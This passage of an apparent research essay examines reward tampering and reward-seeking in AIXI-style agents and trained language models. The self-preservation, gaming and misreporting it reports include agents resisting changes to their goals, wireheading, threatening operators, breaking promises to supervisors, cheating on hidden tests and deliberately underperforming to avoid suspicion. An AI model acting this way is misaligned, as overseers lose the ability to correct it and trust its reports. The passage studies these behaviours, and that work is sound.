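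The constraint answers Mennen's objection to lists, because nobody has to tell the agent which actions count as tampering. It doesn't forbid every kind of tampering. It would allow the agent to fix the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, since a sensor that hadn't been tampered with would also give 0 there, but the agent has no reason to do this.

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy world of 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensors: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go straight to any state. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3, which gave the highest possible reward. The constrained agent calculated the utility functions' probabilities to high precision and then chose only among permitted actions. Under most settings, the permitted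 actions led only to states with accurate sensors.

To do this, it needed two well-chosen states that the designers knew to be honest. *B* and *C* must agree in an honest state, so each such state gives one equation for each of the seven possible rewards. The two states together determined the ten unknown probabilities. Designers of a real system might similarly run it in a few situations where they are sure nothing has interfered with its sensors. But the experiment confirms little beyond the theorem, because its world was built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

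Everitt and Hutter's result covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they leave longer interactions to future work. They also don't know how well the result holds if *B* and *C* agree only approximately. No reward can count against the utility function "whatever my sensor reports", so if it is among the candidates, its prior probability has to be low enough not to matter. They also assume that the person sees the state as it is and rewards it correctly. If the person were instead fooled, as people were by the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, the agent would learn that appearing to hold things is valuable.

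Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent that maximized its current estimate of the utility function at each step, with no constraint, would have a different objective whenever its estimate changed. Under its current objective, the agent would have reason to prevent such changes by avoiding new evidence or even removing its own ability to learn.

### Reward that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keep reward as the objective but limit the period over which the agent maximizes it. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes and chooses each action to maximize reward in the current episode alone. Suppose a plan reduces reward by 5 units in the current episode and adds 1 unit in each of the next 1,000 episodes. Without discounting, AIXI would accept the plan for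 a net gain of 995 units, while BoMAI would reject it because only the loss of 5 falls within the current episode.

An agent with a short horizon might still seize its reward within the episode, so BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its text on a screen and types in replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received every reward it was trying to get.

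However, the rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which the paper calls "a famously mutable substrate". BoMAI might form the hypothesis that its real reward is whatever the memory eventually contains. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. Like the hypothesis about the number at the camera, this one fits all of BoMAI's experience as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

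To make BoMAI reject such hypotheses, the designers penalize memory use. Each hypothesis is a program with limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes, so it can update its model of the outside world between episodes without penalty. But to model how outside events that BoMAI sets off during an episode affect that episode's reward, the program has to track them in its limited memory. Each extra cell of that memory multiplies the program's weight by a number β below 1. If the suspicious hypothesis needs 20 more cells than the true one, its weight falls by a factor of about a million when β is 1/2, and by 10²⁰ when β is 1/10.

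BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- The probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit BoMAI collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.
- As the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will at some point stop using hypotheses in which outside events affect its reward, and never return to them.

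Both results assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment, and the first also assumes that they include the mentor's way of acting. The second also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one.

For the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from ten standard control tasks. Successful agents tended to use wider neural networks for tasks that took more numbers to describe, from a width of 20 for a task with two numbers to 400 and 1,600 for tasks with 24. They don't claim this is conclusive, and the evidence is indirect, because the assumption is about two models of the same room, while the data come from different agents on different tasks.

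Neither result gives a timescale. The theorem would still hold if BoMAI spent any finite number of episodes believing that it had something to gain outside. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, but it is not part of the proof. A harsher memory penalty can also lower the starting weight of the true hypothesis. The paper's upper bound on how much BoMAI explores is inversely proportional to that weight, so making BoMAI safer in the limit may mean that it has to learn from the mentor for longer.

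Inside the room, BoMAI still maximizes reward. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI will look for the most convincing one, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, because the operator can notice a faulty answer and try again. They suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. Another version puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early.

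Cohen and colleagues' confidence depends on what people do with BoMAI's answers. BoMAI has no reason to cause or prevent harm outside the operator's room. A persuasive but flawed drug design could injure patients before anyone found the mistake. Because BoMAI is indifferent to outside harm, it could also threaten to cause some unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

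### Maximizing knowledge

Knowledge-seeking agents avoid the delusion box for a different reason, which is that a forged observation teaches them nothing. Hibbard writes the utility function of Ring and Orseau's version as *u*(*h*) = −ρ(*h*), counted only at the end of the agent's life, where ρ(*h*) is the probability that the agent's initial beliefs gave to the history *h*. The agent therefore prefers histories it initially considered improbable.

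Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent's last action is an experiment. Leaving out a factor common to all the options, the expected score is −1 if the agent already knows the result, −1/2 if there are two equally probable results, and −1/4 if there are four. The agent therefore chooses the experiment whose outcome it can least predict. Wyeth and Hutter's definition includes knowledge-seeking agents as one choice of utility function.

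Nothing in this function refers to people, so a vaccine trial and the release of a virus have the same score if each has four equally probable results. BoMAI uses the same idea more safely, because it uses its expected gain in knowledge only to decide when the mentor takes over, and the mentor then chooses what to do.

### Where the gap goes

Most of these designs repair only the last stage between what the cleaning robot's designers intend and the reward it receives, where the delivered reward departs from the reward rule. An agent that scores its model of the floor gains nothing from tape or steam. This improves on AIXI, and in some cases the improvement has been proven under the stated assumptions. These designs leave the earlier stages unrepaired, and some add new stages.

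| Design | What the designers must supply | A way the cleaning robot could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Utility over histories | A score for every series of actions and images | It finds a forgery that the score doesn't penalize |
| Utility over the modeled world | A specification that matches the right part of the model | It cleans every floor and breaks the vases |
| Value learning | A rule for what counts as evidence of people's wishes | It hides the owner's shoes, having learned that owners without muddy shoes want less cleaning |
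| Constrained value reinforcement learning | Candidate utility functions, and a person who judges correctly | It sweeps dust under the rug and learns that the owner is satisfied |
| Boxed agent | A secure room, a memory penalty and an operator who rewards well | It can only write advice, and the advice is persuasive but wrong |

Replacing reward with a utility function can also make the gap harder to close. If the designers notice that AIXI's reward rule is wrong, they can change it, and AIXI will adapt, as it did when chess losses began to earn reward, provided it hasn't taken control of the reward. Hibbard shows that, under some usual assumptions, an agent with a utility function will not choose to modify that function. Suppose a robot's utility function counts only clean floors, and the robot expects 4,500 clean room-hours over its life. Its owners want to install a new function that also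 protects the vases, which would reduce the total to 4,000. The change would be a loss of 500 under the robot's current function, so the robot has a reason to prevent it.

A value learner should have less reason to resist, because an owner's complaint is evidence about the values it is trying to learn. Everitt and Hutter say one advantage of their constrained agent is that its drive to preserve its goal does not discourage it from learning. They leave open whether the agent would also accept correction from people who wanted to change or stop it.

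## Whether trained AI systems pursue reward as AIXI does

AIXI receives reward in every percept and plans its actions to get more of it. Most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning never receive their reward as an input. Instead, a separate training program uses the reward to adjust the system's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. These adjustments make rewarded behavior more likely, but it doesn't follow that the system behaves that way in order to get reward.

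### Reward as input and reward as training signal

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, shows the difference. A network with weights θ receives an input *s* and takes action *a* with probability π*_θ*(*a* | *s*). A grader then assigns a reward *r*, and the training program changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\, r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that would make the action more probable, and α scales the step. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. In AIXI's formula, reward is part of the score of each possible future. Here, reward multiplies an update made after the network has chosen an action, and the network doesn't receive *r* when it chooses.

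Suppose a network has a single weight, the log-odds of playing to win at chess rather than to lose, and always gets the result it plays for. After training with +1 for wins, it plays to win 95 percent of the time. The teacher then reverses the rule. With a learning rate α of 1, the first win scored −1 lowers the probability to about 94.8 percent, and further games lower it until the network mostly loses. But if training stops before the reversal, the weight no longer changes, and the network keeps playing to win 95 percent of the time.

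The reversal test used earlier on AIXI therefore doesn't work on a network that is still in training, because training will make the network switch to losing even if reward plays no part in how it chooses its moves. To find out whether the network aims at reward, an experimenter has to change what it believes about reward, then see what it does before any new reward changes its weights.

Language models can have such beliefs. They learn about graders and reinforcement learning from the text they train on, and sometimes they find the grading script among the files for a task.

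### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents will generally not make reward their main goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". Turner proposes calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something the agent must want. Suppose the AI later works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but it has no reason to want that, because the earlier presses strengthened its thoughts about trash, not about the button.

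Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without making this their aim. Training also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

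Another objection is that some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner answers that these proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world. If you learned by such an algorithm, and taking a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, you would eventually go there and take it. A real learner may never try the drug, and may have good reason not to. For example, the AI that cares about trash can foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, so less trash would get put away.

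Turner's argument refutes the inference that an agent wants reward just because reward shaped it. It gives weaker support to the prediction that trained agents won't want reward. Turner accepts that an agent can become a reward optimizer if it is already thinking about reward when it receives it, because training then strengthens those thoughts. But Turner asks why an untrained agent would think about reward any more than about the color of the walls.

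There may be no reason to expect a robot that starts with random weights to think about reward. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about tests, scores and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner had not yet analyzed what difference this earlier training makes. Turner also allowed that many kinds of task, such as mazes and sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task-specific habit gains strength only from its own kind of task.

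Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward and would kill people and wirehead unless its reward were something like a constant. But Turner knows of no real system that would approach AIXI through reinforcement learning, and so considers AIXI's behavior irrelevant in practice.

### Agents that plan for reward

In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a network's choices directly without teaching it to predict its environment. Turner's argument is much less convincing for agents that predict reward and compare plans by it. The AIXIjs agent, for example, headed for the tile that rewrote its rewards before it had stepped on it, so no earlier reward from the tile could have reinforced going there.

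An agent pursues reward as AIXI does if it uses a forecast of reward to choose its actions. It can do this without a model of its environment, as Kim and Lee's agent does.

Even an agent that plans for high reward may not try to tamper with it. In a discussion of *Physics of RL*, a post about when training produces reward-seeking, a commenter distinguishes whether an AI plans ahead from whether it treats the process that produces its reward as something it can change. The commenter imagines an AI rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

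| | Treats the reward process as changeable | Treats the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Plots to seize its reward signal and set it to the maximum | Plots to force the user into endless exercise |
| Does not plan ahead | Tampers a little by chance, and training reinforces it | Pressures the user a little by chance, and training reinforces it |

AIXI belongs in the top left, because its hypotheses cover the sensors and cables that deliver its reward. An agent that plans with a fixed formula for scoring steps and sleep belongs in the top right. It can be just as dangerous to the user, but it does not try to maximize the reward signal as AIXI does.

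### Whether capable agents converge on AIXI

AIXI Labs claims that powerful reinforcement learners with long horizons that never stop learning converge on some version of AIXI. If so, AIXI is relevant to real systems. The organization's founders say that the claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that they are unsure what path the convergence takes or how close it gets. Cole Wyeth provisionally defends the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model that captures the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no trained system ever adopts AIXI's objective.

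An agent can approach AIXI's performance without sharing its objective. Suppose Turner's AI gets as much reward as AIXI would wherever reward depends on trash. The difference in objectives appears only when reward can be obtained another way, for example if handling trash brings an average reward of 0.6 per cycle and pressing an unguarded button brings 1. An agent that matched AIXI's reward there too would have to press the button, and by Turner's definition it would be a reward optimizer, whatever went on inside it.

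A trained agent whose performance converged to AIXI's in all environments would behave as AIXI does, including by wireheading. It would not if its performance converged only in the environments people use for training, and those contained no unguarded reward buttons. An agent that keeps learning over a long life is more likely to come across such a button, and a single accidental press may be enough for training to start reinforcing further presses. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

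Current training mostly lacks both a long horizon and continual learning. Developers usually train language models on separate episodes and score each one, which does not directly train the model to sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in another. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accordingly describes a reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions. Redwood uses "fitness-seekers" for a family of AIs that pursue reward or closely related signs of success in training.

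Different copies of such a model would generally not share a goal, and people could satisfy many of them with modest or trivial resources. In this respect they resemble BoMAI, the boxed agent that maximizes reward only within the current episode, more than AIXI. Redwood still expects that wildly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk of people losing control.

### When training favors reward-seeking

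Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. But the paper argues that the same reasons make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible, so a model could acquire a goal close to reward rather than reward itself.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when trained systems come to pursue reward. In the model, a system attempts a task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by relying on skills specific to the task. Training makes the more successful kind of attempt more common, and the system gets better at whichever kind it uses.

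A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose a system reasons about reward in 1 attempt in 1,000, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, while the others succeed 50 percent of the time. If each round of training changes the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds of reasoning about reward rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 20 rounds, the system does so in about 4 percent of attempts. Suppose its task-specific skills then improve until both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, so the growth stops.

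When the system moves to an unfamiliar environment, its old skills don't help, so attempts that rely on task-specific skills again succeed only 50 percent of the time. But its tendency to reason about reward carries over. After another 20 rounds, it reasons about reward in about 60 percent of attempts. If it had stayed in the first environment, the figure would still be 4 percent.

The post's own model trains on all environments at once and allows some transfer of both tendencies and skills. More varied training also favors reward-seeking in this model, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to prevail, and the relationship is roughly a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales.

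These conditions may not hold. One commenter argues that if reasoning about reward helps only by drawing on skills the system needs anyway, it is extra work that training shouldn't favor. The commenter adds that arithmetic also generalizes well across tasks without being reward-seeking. According to the post itself, even endless training need not produce a reward-seeker, because a system could in principle memorize the right action for every training environment.

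*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Apollo Research, a safety organization, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. They tested the framework on several models and training setups.

A framework of this kind describes how common a trait becomes, but models with different goals can take the same actions. Suppose one model pursues reward for its own sake, while another pursues it only so that training will leave its real goal unchanged. If both take the same actions and get the same rewards, those rewards give training no basis for favoring either.

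### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about what their grader rewards and measured how their behavior changed. They used four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

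Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve the claim or recognize that it is being tested. In one case, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established facts. None of the documents showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't just imitate an example.

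A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The documents therefore also said that someone else preferred the opposite style. This was either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of the model with opposite beliefs and calculated

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

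Here *R* is how often a copy's code has feature *f*. The first copy's documents say that the grader *G* favors code with *f* and the other authority *D* favors code without it. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The gap is positive if the model tends to follow the grader's preference and negative if it tends to follow the other authority's. If AIXI believed the documents and expected the grader's score to be its reward, it would always follow the grader's preference, and the gap would be 1.

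The first experiments used three style choices in Python code with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities in both directions, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models sided with the grader more at later checkpoints, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

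The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
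|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the difference was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a particular authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to incomplete training.

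They also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood trained them on coding problems. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

The o3 results are good evidence that the model's beliefs about the grader affected what it did, and that this effect grew during training. Turner expected concern for reward to be relatively weak and secondary, but on the honesty tests the late checkpoint gave reward more weight than what OpenAI's leadership wanted. This doesn't refute Turner's account of how reward changes a network, because the model had already learned about graders from text. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

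The experiment doesn't show that reward is the model's intrinsic objective. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means. The gap could also come from either an expectation of reward or a general habit of doing what graders like. AIXI, by contrast, would ignore the grader if it knew that no reward would follow. In one transcript, the late checkpoint broke its promise after recalling that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. That looks more like expecting a reward, but the researchers selected the transcript as a striking example.

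So far the finding hasn't been replicated in another model family. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This may mean that Olmo's training didn't make it a reward-seeker, or that the documents didn't change its beliefs in a way that affected its behavior. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

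According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo remarked that it might be in a test. This doesn't show that Olmo pursues reward, because a model can notice a test without trying to score well on it.

### Models that set their own reward

A model whose reward depends on how it grades its own answers can increase that reward by inflating the grades. The 2025 paper *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested language models in this situation and found that they gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate. Models that graded themselves but whose grades did not affect their reward showed no such inflation.

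AIXI would also do this, but the behavior doesn't show that the models were aiming at reward. If high grades bring reward, training reinforces giving them, even if the model has no beliefs about what its grades are for. To tell whether the model was aiming at reward, an experimenter would need to change its beliefs about whether the grades count, as in the o3 study.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, set the rewards for its own answers. Zhong asked it questions, mostly about itself, then asked what reward from 0 to 9 it would give its answer. That number became the reward for the answer. The reply giving the number was rewarded only for naming a valid number, so training didn't directly reinforce generous grades.

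AIXI would name 9 every time, because it counts all the reward that follows from an action, regardless of which action the designer meant to reward. In Zhong's setup, the training program determines which reply each reward reinforces, so naming a 9 reinforces the answer, not the habit of naming 9s.

The training method, GRPO, also removes the value of a uniformly high score. It compares 16 answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 scored 9, none would be above average and none would be reinforced. This would be a perfect result for AIXI, but it would have the same effect on the network as 16 scores of 0.

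Zhong ran the training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one expressed love for the universe, and one produced strings of hyphenated words. Another praised its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved full marks, which looks like reward hacking. But the variety is hard to explain if all the models were pursuing the highest possible reward. It better fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever happened to come before it.

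### Cheating and its motives

Cheating is easier to observe than a model's objective. The evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and Højmark and colleagues report that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. These results show that the model did something other than what people asked, but not that it cheated for the sake of reward.

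OpenAI notes in its summary of the o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about reward, and a reward-seeker may do honest work because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

Changing what a cheating model believes could help to identify its motive. Suppose it learns that passing the tests no longer brings reward. Or suppose it learns that they still do, but that its rewards no longer affect its training or its future. Different motives predict different responses:

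| Why the model cheats | If passing tests no longer brings reward | If reward no longer affects its future |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps cheating | Keeps cheating |
| It wants the tests to pass | Keeps cheating | Keeps cheating |
| It wants reward for its own sake | Stops | Keeps cheating |
| It wants reward to protect another goal | Stops | Stops |

The o3 experiment resembles the first change, since it altered the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. Only the second change would distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake, as AIXI does, from one that pursues it as a means to another goal.

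A model's stated reasons are incomplete evidence of whether it pursues reward. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Even an explicit reason can be ambiguous. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It may have been seeking the approval of whoever checked, or trying to avoid detection for some other reason.

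Researchers can also look for reward-seeking inside a model. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation had been helping it get reward. But AIXI's model of checkmate also helps it win at chess, even though checkmate is not its goal, and a language model could likewise use its knowledge of the grader to pursue something else.
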